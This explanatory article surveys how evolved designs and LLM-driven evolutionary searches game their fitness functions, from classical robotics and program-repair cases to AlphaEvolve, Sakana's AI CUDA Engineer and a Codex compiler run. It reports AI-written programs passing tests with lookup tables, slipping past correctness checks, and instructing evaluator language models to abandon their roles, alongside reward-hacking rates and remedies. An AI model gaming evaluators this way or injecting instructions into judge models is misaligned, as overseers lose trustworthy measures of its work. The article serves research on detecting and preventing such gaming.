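| EvoQuantLab, CSI 500 | 15 weeks | 1.61 | 0.9 |
| EvoQuantLab, S&P 500 | 15 weeks | 1.61 | 0.9 |
| EvoQuantLab, cryptocurrencies | 10 weeks | 3.71 | 1.6 |
| S&P 500 fund, buy-and-hold | 9 years | 0.85 | 2.6 |

Only the passive fund reaches 2. The evolved strategies may have a modest advantage, but none of these tests is long enough to establish it. MadEvolve's Bitcoin programs are an exception. Their results are four to five standard errors above zero after ten months, so luck is less of a concern than whether the simulator is accurate.

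Conclusions can also change with the choice of test. According to Neely and colleagues, Allen and Karjalainen found rules in a 1995 draft that beat buy-and-hold after costs in 1970–1989. In the version published in 1999, they tested rules from ten training periods on data up to 1995 and found no consistent advantage.

Finally, the best strategies may never be published, because competitors who copied a profitable rule would reduce its profit. A firm that makes thousands of trades a day could also confirm a small advantage within months, as Gencay points out, while outsiders would see nothing. The published record may therefore understate what evolutionary search can do. But failed searches also go unpublished, and they are probably far more common, because hiding a failure takes no effort. Secret successes could explain the poor public results, but they give an investor no reason to trust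 a particular evolved strategy.

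## How have evolved designs and programs gamed their fitness functions?

Evolved creatures, circuits and programs have gamed their fitness functions in much the same ways as trading strategies. The main historical record is a collection of first-hand anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues released in 2018 and published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. For the 2018 version, they chose 32 stories from 90 submissions. The stories show what can go wrong, but not how often, because researchers volunteered them and the editors picked the best.

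### Scores that rewarded the wrong thing

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. To get them to move across land, he scored each one on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures that evolved were tall and rigid, and they moved by falling over. Some added a somersault to travel further. If speed is measured at the centre of mass, a uniform tower 20 metres high that topples without slipping moves 10 metres sideways, which averages 1 metre per second, and a tower twice as high scores twice as much. Sims prevented this by giving each creature time to fall and settle before scoring began.

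Peter Krcah's first fix to his fitness function for jumping created a second loophole. The original function scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. It usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes it produced the motionless towers described earlier. He therefore switched to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times as high. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

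A motionless tower earned nothing under the new score, but height still helped, because a longer pole swings its foot higher. A stricter score would use the lowest point of the whole body at each moment, but a tall creature could still earn points by pulling up its feet as it fell.

Other loopholes come from requirements so obvious to experts that nobody writes them down. Christian Gagné's team evolved a system of lenses that outperformed two earlier families of designs, thought likely to be optimal, by a factor of two. It met the specification, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer tried to work out the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard geological score based on how well the waves align. The high-scoring solutions were chaotic piles of angular rocks, which an expert rejected at once. Lehman and colleagues don't report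 a fix for either problem. A limit on thickness would have excluded the lens, but a rule for what natural rock looks like is harder to write.

Tests written for human programmers have similar gaps. GenProg is a genetic programming system that tries to repair faulty software, and its basic fitness function counts how many tests a repaired program passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In another project, the fitness function limited processor time to stop runaway programs, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time. Comparing the sorted list with the original would have caught the empty list, and a limit on elapsed time would have caught the sleeping programs.

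### Faults in the evaluator

In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores even though they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files. With no correct output to compare against, the test code gave every candidate full marks, so selection had no basis for favoring any of them. According to Lehman and colleagues, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions eventually led to working repairs in all three GenProg cases.

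Robert Feldt's evolved aircraft brakes exploited a number too large for the computer to store. He became suspicious because near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers, when he had expected the problem to take many generations. The evolutionary algorithm had no bugs, so the fault was in the simulator. The anecdote doesn't include his fix, but rejecting any force greater than real brakes can apply would have worked. His experience led to early research on using evolution to find bugs in software.

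William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new structure like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. They scored each arrangement with the physicists' own well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point, where the model gave a very low energy. The physicists patched the model to prevent this, and the next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

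Sims met a subtler fault when he evolved swimmers. His simulator used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each time step. For a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, this multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + (ωΔt)²,

where ω is the rate of swing in radians per second and Δt is the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the part gains about 1% in energy over 100 steps. If it twitches ten times as fast, it gains about 170%. Creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts therefore got free energy and shot through the water at impossible speeds, until Sims patched the simulator.

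Nick Cheney's simulator for soft robots saved computation by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and during the long steps they sank into the ground without the program detecting a collision. The program then pushed them out, and the repeated pushes made them vibrate across the floor. Cheney's team raised the minimum size, changed the formula for the time step and added damping on contact with the ground.

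The collection has many more such faults:

| Intended goal | What evolved | Why it scored well |
|---|---|---|
| Creatures that jump | Bodies that knocked two of their own corners together | A collision error threw them into the air |
| A program that wins at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | Moves extremely far from the other pieces | Opponents' programs enlarged the board, ran out of memory and forfeited |
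| Video-game robots that walk round walls | A wiggle that carried them up the walls | The game engine had a little-known bug |
| High scores in the Atari game Q*bert | A sequence of moves that finished the first level without starting the next | The game kept awarding points, up to nearly a million |

The previous best score in Q*bert was about 24,000. People had played the game for decades, but even its original developers had not known about that bug.

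### Unintended patterns and behaviour under test

In a study of how to learn new skills without losing old ones, evolved networks exploited the fact that food and poison alternated. The researchers had randomised which objects were edible in each generation so that networks would have to learn the answers rather than inherit them, but they had not randomised the order in which the objects appeared. The best networks had almost no connections. The researchers solved the problem by shuffling the order.

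Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to behave differently when he tested them. The organisms were short programs that copied themselves, and performing certain computing tasks made them run faster and so copy themselves faster. They had no explicit fitness function, because those that copied themselves fastest became more common without one. To study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, Ofria tried to prevent any improvement in copying speed. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

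The organisms' copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Mutants that were fast everywhere were deleted, but any that happened to be slow only on the test inputs survived and copied quickly outside the test.

Ofria first tried to fix the problem by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. Some organisms then evolved to perform the speed-enhancing tasks only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. If ten such mutants arose independently, there was a 99.9% chance that at least one would pass, and its unmutated copies would not be tested again. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each family line and removing, during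 normal running, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

### Circuits that depended on the laboratory

Testing candidates on real hardware avoids a simulator's errors but introduces assumptions about the hardware and its surroundings. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved on a reconfigurable chip, an array of logic cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock and with at most 100 cells. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, tens of thousands of times faster than the 10 kHz tone repeats.

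A string of 1,800 bits specified each circuit. The evaluator loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and recorded iₜ, the output voltage added up over burst t. The score was

fitness ∝ |k₁ × Σ iₜ (1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × Σ iₜ (10 kHz bursts)|,

so the best circuit would give a high output for one tone and a low output for the other. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by only 0.7%, but they closed a loophole. The measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones. With equal constants, a useless circuit that copied its input to its output therefore scored above zero, and the search got stuck there.

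By about generation 4,100, the best circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. Only 32 cells contributed to its behaviour. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet holding them at a fixed value made the circuit perform worse. They probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit achieved the goal, but only under narrow conditions. It worked across the range of about 10°C to which the population had been exposed, but began to make errors at 23.5°C and 43°C. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new location, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The fitness function tested circuits in only one corner of one chip, although an engineer would take it for granted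 that a design should work anywhere on any chip of the same type. Thompson proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

A later experiment on real hardware produced an accidental radio. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe Paul Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal, from ten transistors. The target frequency was 25 kHz. The score was

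fitness = a + k × (f_min/f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 readings, and k is a constant. The ratio f_min/f_max rewards a steady frequency. Below 60 Hz the circuit earned only a, which stopped it from getting credit for the 50 Hz hum of the mains supply.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, with tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. The 20 readings took only 2 milliseconds, short enough for the signals to stay steady and score well.

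Layzell had rewarded signal strength, even for noise, because preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation had failed. This helped the search get started, but it also rewarded circuits for amplifying other devices' signals. He had anticipated interference from the mains but not from the computers. A shielded enclosure would have removed the radio signals, and longer readings might have exposed them. Another group of circuits worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that measured them, and some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

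### How often does a passing score mean success?

Program repair offers a measured rate of gaming. The developers of the repair tool GenProg reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large, widely used programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined all 414 of its reported patches (code changes). Only 110 actually produced the right output on every test, and only five of those (4.5%) were correct, fixing two bugs between them.

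The other 304 patches had passed because of faults in how two programs were tested. The test script for PHP, a programming language, was itself written in PHP. The evaluator ran this script on the patched version of PHP, so a bad patch could break the test meant to catch it. The evaluator also ignored the part of the exit code that records a crash, so a crash could count as a pass. These faults let through 167 bad patches. For libtiff, which handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program reported no error, not that the image was right. This let through the other 137.

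Even after the evaluator was repaired, patches could still pass by deleting functionality. Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 did only that. Typically, one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, so a patch that deleted the faulty code passed every test. One patch removed a faulty safety check from libtiff and reopened a security hole that its developers had closed.

To see how much the rest of the search contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It deletes code, forces a condition to always be true or always be false, or makes a function return early. They compared it with GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE. RSRepair searches at random, while AE searches in a fixed order.

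| System | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a patch that passes every test | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | (new system, tested on 105) | 27 | 3 |

Deleting code alone did at least as well as evolution. Most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so the fitness function was in effect a pass-or-fail score and gave GenProg little guidance.

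Stronger tests did not lead GenProg to better patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg can only delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the same program. The search space of a competing system, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg's contained only three of those patches. For most of the bugs, GenProg probably could not have produced a correct patch even with a perfect fitness function.

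Qi and colleagues belong to a group that develops competing repair systems, but their verdicts are easy to check. They compared the patches with the developers' fixes and published a test that exposes the fault in each incorrect patch they analysed. They also point out that 36 of the 105 supposed bugs were deliberate changes to what a program did.

### Program repair since the audit

GenProg's developers accepted part of the criticism. In *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* (2015), Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues explain that they used tests written by each program's original developers. They concede that some of these tests, notably libtiff's, are too weak to support strong claims about correctness, and they thank Qi and colleagues for studying the problem. In 2017 they published a further note with results from alternative test scripts.

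*Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr, Le Goues and colleagues, 2015) tested GenProg on 956 faulty programs that students had written for an introductory course. The study used one set of tests to create the patches and an independent set to evaluate them. GenProg's patches often overfitted, passing the first set while breaking features those tests barely covered. When a program had few faults, the patched version was often worse than the original. Better test coverage reduced the damage.

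The students overfitted too. GenProg and RSRepair overfitted less than the students did when the instructor had written the tests from the assignment's requirements, and more when a program had generated the tests to cover all the code. The programs were tiny, and the instructor's own solutions had only 13 to 24 lines, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional programmers.

Later systems have relied less on the original tests. Prophet, from the same group as Kali, learned from past human fixes which patches were likely to be right, and it produced correct patches for 14 of GenProg's 105 bugs. Opad, which Yang (2017) describes, generates extra tests for crashes and memory errors. It filtered out 321 (75%) of 427 overfitted patches from GenProg, AE, Kali and SPR. Motwani, Soto and colleagues extended the study of overfitting to real Java programs in *Quality of Automated Program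 Repair on Real-World Defects*, again with GenProg among the systems tested. A patch no longer counts as a proven repair just because it passes the tests used to create it, and Fan Long, one of the auditors, later credited the audit with reshaping how researchers evaluate repair systems.

### An antenna that no engineer had proposed

A strange design can be a valid solution rather than a sign of gaming. Babak Hodjat evolved a set of rules for routing a signal, and the best solution seemed to have too few rules to work. His team suspected a fault in the fitness function, so they tested the solution on every possible case, and it was right every time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved wheeled robots that drove towards a light while spinning. The spinning looked inefficient, but the evolved design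 worked at higher speeds than the textbook one and coped better with differences between robots.

The best-documented success is an antenna for Space Technology 5, a NASA mission of three small satellites. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved instructions for bending a wire, such as "go forward 1 cm" or "rotate", and scored each antenna in a simulator. When NASA changed the mission's orbit, the antenna had to send and receive signals directly overhead as well as to the sides. Their first design had four identical arms, and its symmetry left a blind spot overhead. They therefore changed the encoding to a single unbranched arm and revised the fitness function to

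F = reflection score × gain error × unevenness,

which the search minimised.

The reflection score was based on how much of the signal bounced back where the cable meets the antenna. It strongly rewarded reducing reflection in antennas that missed the requirement, but not in those that comfortably exceeded it, so the score didn't favor sacrificing other qualities for needlessly low reflection. Unevenness measured how much the signal varied as the satellite spun.

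Gain is the strength of the signal in a given direction, in decibels relative to an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. For most directions the penalty for a gain of g was

- 0, if g was at least 2;
- 2 − g, if g was between 0 and 2;
- 2 + 3 × (0 − g), if g was below 0.

A gain of 1 therefore received a penalty of 1 point, and a gain of −1 received a penalty of 5. The evaluator multiplied each penalty by a weight for its direction and added up the results. The mission required a gain of only 0 in the most important directions and −5 overhead, so aiming for 2 left a margin for differences between the simulated antenna and the real one.

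Taken literally, the formula also has a loophole. An antenna that met every gain target would have a gain error of zero, so F would be zero, the best possible score, however badly the antenna did on the other two measures. As well as scoring designs with F, the team built the winning antenna and tested it in a chamber that absorbs stray reflections, where it met the mission's requirements. It went into space on 22 March 2006, and Linden and colleagues describe it as the first computer-evolved hardware to do so.

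They also compared their evolved antennas with a conventional one a contractor had designed for the same mission. Each satellite carried two antennas, so they measured pairs on a model of the spacecraft. Two conventional antennas had an efficiency of 38%, one of each type had 80%, and two evolved antennas had 93%. The evolved design took about three person-months of work, against five for the conventional one, and the redesign for the new orbit took less than a month. A comparison with one contractor's antenna, made by the team that evolved the alternative, doesn't show that evolution generally beats antenna engineers. But the team measured the evolved antenna's advantage on real hardware, so the result didn't depend on the simulator used to select the design.

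## What changes when a language model writes the new candidates?

A language model can read a program before changing it, so it usually needs far fewer attempts than random mutation to find an improvement. It can also write exploits that random mutation would almost never produce.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve scores and selects from a population of programs in the usual loop, but a language model writes the new versions after reading some of the better programs. The user supplies a prompt explaining the task, an evaluator, and a marked block of code, which is the only code the model may rewrite (Bérczi, 2026, *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*). MadEvolve and QuantaAlpha use similar loops for trading.

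AlphaEvolve's predecessor at Google DeepMind was FunSearch. Georgiev and colleagues compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Programs the model writes per search | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| What the model sees | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, feedback and detailed instructions |
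| Benefit from a larger language model | None | Better results |

According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), FunSearch used two million programs and $800 to $1,400 of cloud computing to find a single mathematical construction. ShinkaEvolve, a later system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, has set records on several other tasks, in some cases with as few as 150 programs.

Fewer programs are enough because the changes aren't random. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes how such systems replace the two classical operators. For mutation, the model reads one parent, analyzes its algorithm and proposes a specific edit. For crossover, it reads two or more parents and combines their ideas. Suppose an improvement needs two changes that raise the score only when made together, and there are 1,000 possible changes of each kind. Random mutation has a one-in-a-million chance of making the right pair, and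 selection can't help find them one at a time. A language model that analyzes the program correctly can make both changes in one edit.

The model also uses information that the fitness function doesn't contain. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small sets of points with a certain geometric property, and it found only sets much larger than the best known. When they ran it again and told it in the prompt that a smaller size was possible, it improved at once and eventually matched the best known size to within a small error. They report that subject experts always got better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did.

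A stronger model needs fewer attempts, but it can cost more overall. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times more per word, but it still reached a new record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that mixed in a cheap model sometimes beat runs that used only expensive ones, possibly because the cheap model's weaker ideas added variety.

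When a language model writes the candidates, even a small search can be likely to find an exploit. In the earlier example, a search of 25,000 random candidates had a 92% chance of finding a one-in-10,000 exploit. If a language model writes the exploit once in 100 attempts, a search of 200 candidates has an 87% chance. The model's rate could well be higher than that of random search, because many exploits need several coordinated steps that raise the fitness score only when all of them are in place, and a model can write those steps together. It may also have read about similar tricks during training.

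### How AlphaEvolve's programs cheated

Some of the cheating that Georgiev and colleagues saw was possible because evaluators checked a rule only at sample points. For example, if a function must never fall below zero but the evaluator checks it only at whole numbers, −sin²(πx) passes, because it equals zero at every whole number, though it is negative everywhere else. Checking every tenth of a unit would catch this function but miss −sin²(10πx).

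Bérczi encountered a different kind of leak while looking for a measure of how complicated a singularity is (a point where a shape crosses itself or comes to a sharp tip). The measure had to fall as a standard procedure simplified the shape, which would help prove that the procedure always finishes. Some early candidates used a by-product that accumulates as the procedure runs, so they could fall just by tracking how far it had run, whether or not the shape was getting simpler. Bérczi then restricted the candidates to a fixed list of measurements and checked that the same input always gave the same output.

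A later candidate made no errors on the 71 test cases, but Bérczi found a counterexample to a conjecture based on it. After Bérczi expanded the test set to 100 difficult cases, the search found another measure that made no errors, but that doesn't prove the new measure works in general either.

Evaluators that contain a language model have further weaknesses. In one experiment by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify hidden mathematical functions. A program earned 1,000 units for each correct answer. It lost 1 unit each time it looked up the function's value at a point, and 10 units each time it asked a simple question of a second language model, which had been given the function and told not to reveal it. Each program was tested on about a hundred functions, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap model. Certain phrasings of the question sometimes led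 the model to repeat the function in its reply, and soon the best programs were those that extracted the answer fastest. Limiting the replies to "yes" or "no" stopped this, but the cheap model's answers were often wrong.

Another experiment used a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors, which hid prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third's honesty depended on the question. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door. Cheap language models played the guards. The score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors, and choosing a door at random would score $70.

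AlphaEvolve quickly found questions that guarantee $110 if the guards follow their rules, but the questions earned only $83 because the guards misunderstood them. Clearer wording raised this to $94. The model writing the programs then proposed attacking the simulation instead of following the puzzle's rules, since the guards were language models with assigned roles. Later programs scored the full $110 by telling the guards to abandon their roles and answer truthfully.

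In the older anecdotes, variation found a weakness by chance and selection spread it. Here the model described the weakness in words and then wrote programs to exploit it. The evaluator fault had also lowered the correct solution's score by $27, so a program that gamed the evaluator could beat it.

### Optimal only where it was scored

Georgiev and colleagues also gave AlphaEvolve a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The aim is to cover an n × n grid with as few non-overlapping rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. A simple arrangement uses 2n − 2 tiles. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, so a 36 × 36 grid needs 45 tiles instead of 70.

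The researchers prompted AlphaEvolve for a method that worked for every n, but their evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. When the researchers ran one of them on other sizes, it was optimal for only some. The best general method differs slightly from the one for perfect squares, and the score gave it no advantage. This is a loophole, since the evaluator counted the tiles correctly. Testing the program on larger perfect squares would not have revealed the problem.

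A prompt can influence which programs the model writes but not which ones survive, so a requirement that appears only in the prompt is not enforced.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known public failure is Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, announced in February 2025. It combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics chips. Sakana claimed that the kernels often ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard operations in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

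Outsiders tested the published kernels within days, and one tester found that a kernel with a large claimed speed-up was about three times slower than the standard version. A memory-handling fault in the evaluation code had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI admitted that its system had found a way to cheat and said it would revise its results.

Sakana AI later rebuilt its benchmark as robust-kbench. The company's paper *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* says existing kernel benchmarks have exploitable loopholes and test too narrow a range of conditions. The new system still evolves kernels, but language models first screen out those that look incorrect. Sakana AI reports that the system still produces kernels faster than PyTorch's for practical uses.

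### How often do gains fail to carry over?

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 paper from Weco AI, measured how often coding agents raise a visible score without improving a hidden, more realistic one. In 43 kernel tasks, the visible score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. In ten algorithm problems, such as scheduling and packing, the agents saw results on a few test cases, and the hidden score covered the full set.

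The visible score improved but the hidden score did not in 73.8% of kernel optimisations and 46.8% of algorithm optimisations. On the kernel tasks, the gap between visible and hidden success grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

These agents used tree search rather than evolutionary search. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which reprints the paper, explains that all five configurations used the same tree search, which repeatedly edits promising programs. This is close to evolution but has no crossover. The configurations differed only in whether and when the agent reviewed its own work for signs of gaming. Reviewing after every new best score lowered the kernel rate from 78.5% to 59.1% but raised the algorithm rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

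These rates probably overstate how common exploits that look deliberate are. If a kernel takes up 1% of a model's training time, making it twice as fast saves only 0.5% of that time, and measurement noise could hide the gain. Kernels that failed to run in the hidden test also counted as gaming. For the algorithm problems, the rates mostly measure overfitting to a small set of cases.

*SpecBench* tests agents on 30 larger programming tasks, from a text parser to an operating system. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden ones check combinations of features that the instructions already require. Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Among tasks that take more than 25,000 lines of code, the largest gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 100 percentage points. Larger models had smaller gaps, and longer searches did not reliably close them.

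In one run, OpenAI's Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked up the answers. The lookup program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the lookup program because its visible score was higher.

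Such blatant exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together, which may reflect limited ability as much as gaming. People supervising an agent can miss gaps too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a different compiler under constant human supervision, using a respected suite of over 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. In nearly all the failures, it accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected, which the suite had never tested for.

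### Exploits in evolutionary runs

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 new programs per run. They measured how often the best program from a run had done the task.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
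| Assigning work to AI servers | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 |
| Sending data between cloud regions | No data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data between cloud regions | A false price for the transfer | 2 of 113 |
| Packing circles in a square | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points in a triangle | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The evaluators for the last two tasks check the whole answer, and no exploits got past them. The second column gives typical or extreme examples, and some of the other invalid programs were less blatant.

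An earlier paper by the same team, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), *Evolution or Illusion?*, explains the transaction exploit. The score was

1,000,000/(1 + total time taken by the schedules).

The best complete schedules took 227 units of time and scored 4,386. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that every transaction was included. One program scheduled only one transaction from each batch of 100, took 46 units and scored 21,277.

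Only two of the 40 runs of that system found this version of the exploit, but researchers often run a search several times and keep the best result. At a rate of two in 40, someone who runs ten searches has about a 40% chance of ending up with the exploit. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs were all versions of it.

Some of the newest evidence points towards less gaming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search in which agents rewrite the software that guides their own work, and a numerical grade decides which versions survive. The researchers tested successive versions on 38 kernel problems not used in selection, and later versions in the lineage gamed less often. They don't know which changes caused this. The grade did not measure gaming, so another search might not show the same decline.

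### Does evolution deserve the credit?

A language model might find equally good programs without evolution. The simplest test is independent sampling, which means giving the model the same task many times without showing it earlier attempts, then keeping the best program.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. The other method showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Each problem had only one ShinkaEvolve run, so luck could have affected some of these results.

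The prompt can also determine the outcome of such comparisons. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square includes expert hints. All three runs with that prompt reached the best result, but only one of three did without the hints. A comparison in which only one system gets the hints therefore partly measures the effect of the hints.

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, used selection without a population. Their method asks the model for many edits of the best program so far, replaces that program with the best edit if the edit is at least as good, and repeats. On circle packing, it clearly beat independent sampling and, with a fairly small model, slightly improved on the best published result in under five hours. On a problem about sets of whole numbers, it did no better than independent sampling. Each method got the same number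 of model responses in these comparisons, but a response that edits a long program can take more compute than one that starts afresh.

In their October paper, Oved and colleagues correct for that difference in computation by counting tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Each new program in an evolutionary search used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompt includes earlier programs and the systems make extra calls. An independent sample used only 4,000 to 6,000. A run of 200 programs at 23,000 tokens each therefore uses as many tokens as 920 independent samples at 5,000 each, so comparing it with only 200 samples gives evolution more than four times as many tokens.

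The table shows evolution's best score divided by the best score from independent sampling, with exploits removed and both methods using the same number of tokens. Each range covers the three evolutionary systems.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a triangle | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not run |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not run |
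| Data transfer | 0.99–1.05 | not run | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transactions | 1.02–1.04 | not run | 1.15–1.25 |
| AI servers | 1.00 | not run | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system. Before the correction for exploits, the largest apparent advantage was fivefold and came from the program that skipped nearly all the transactions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average advantage was 30%, so the value of evolution depends on the model as well as the task. All three models tested are small, and stronger ones may give different results.

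These figures may understate evolution's advantage. When the comparison ended because the independent samples ran out, sampling had almost stopped improving, while evolution was still getting better. A small percentage lead can also matter a great deal. The record for packing 26 circles is a total radius of about 2.636. If evolution reached that record with a 4% lead over sampling, sampling would be at about 2.53, far from a record.

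The number of runs can also change how systems rank. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, one system came last of three on the data-transfer task when each had a single run, but first when each had 40. Many published comparisons use only one run.

The most recent comparison, from November 2026, favours evolution slightly. In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models*, Pirazzini and Lange (2026) searched for faster programs to fit linear relationships to data. On one task, a single evolutionary run of 200 programs produced an algorithm 1.15 times as fast as the best of 200 independent samples. But the best algorithm from two evolutionary runs of 100 programs each was slower than the best independent sample, so the differences may be partly luck. Both methods were given the same number of programs, not the same number of tokens, so evolution probably used more tokens.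 Lange is also one of ShinkaEvolve's developers.

Evolution seems most useful when a good program can keep improving through many small edits, as in the triangle problem. When a fresh attempt is nearly as good, evolution adds little for its extra cost. In some cases, a better definition of the problem helps more than a better search. On one of the nine mathematical problems, where lower scores are better, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all improved the previous best from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the evaluator to allow a wider class of functions and make them easier to optimise. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482.

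## What makes a fitness function harder to game?

Most remedies for gaming address only one kind of failure. For example, reading the score critically can reveal a loophole but not overfitting, and sealed data can expose overfitting but not a leak that also affects the sealed data. There is also little evidence for most remedies, because researchers who find an exploit usually patch it without measuring how well the patch works.

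### Looking for loopholes before the run

Before a search starts, a designer can ask what the worst candidate with a high score would look like. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for AlphaEvolve that automates part of this. The user describes a problem in ordinary language, and an assistant drafts the prompt, the starting program and the evaluator. A critique agent, a language model with a list of exploits that AlphaEvolve's developers had seen before, then checks the draft for the same weaknesses. The user can also test the evaluator on a small scale before starting a run that may take days and thousands of model calls.

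Eleven mathematicians used the system for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. Bäuerle and colleagues conclude from interviews, messages and logs that the critique agent was good at catching common exploits before a run. Exploits still appeared often during runs. One participant reported that runs that seemed to be doing well often relied on an exploit.

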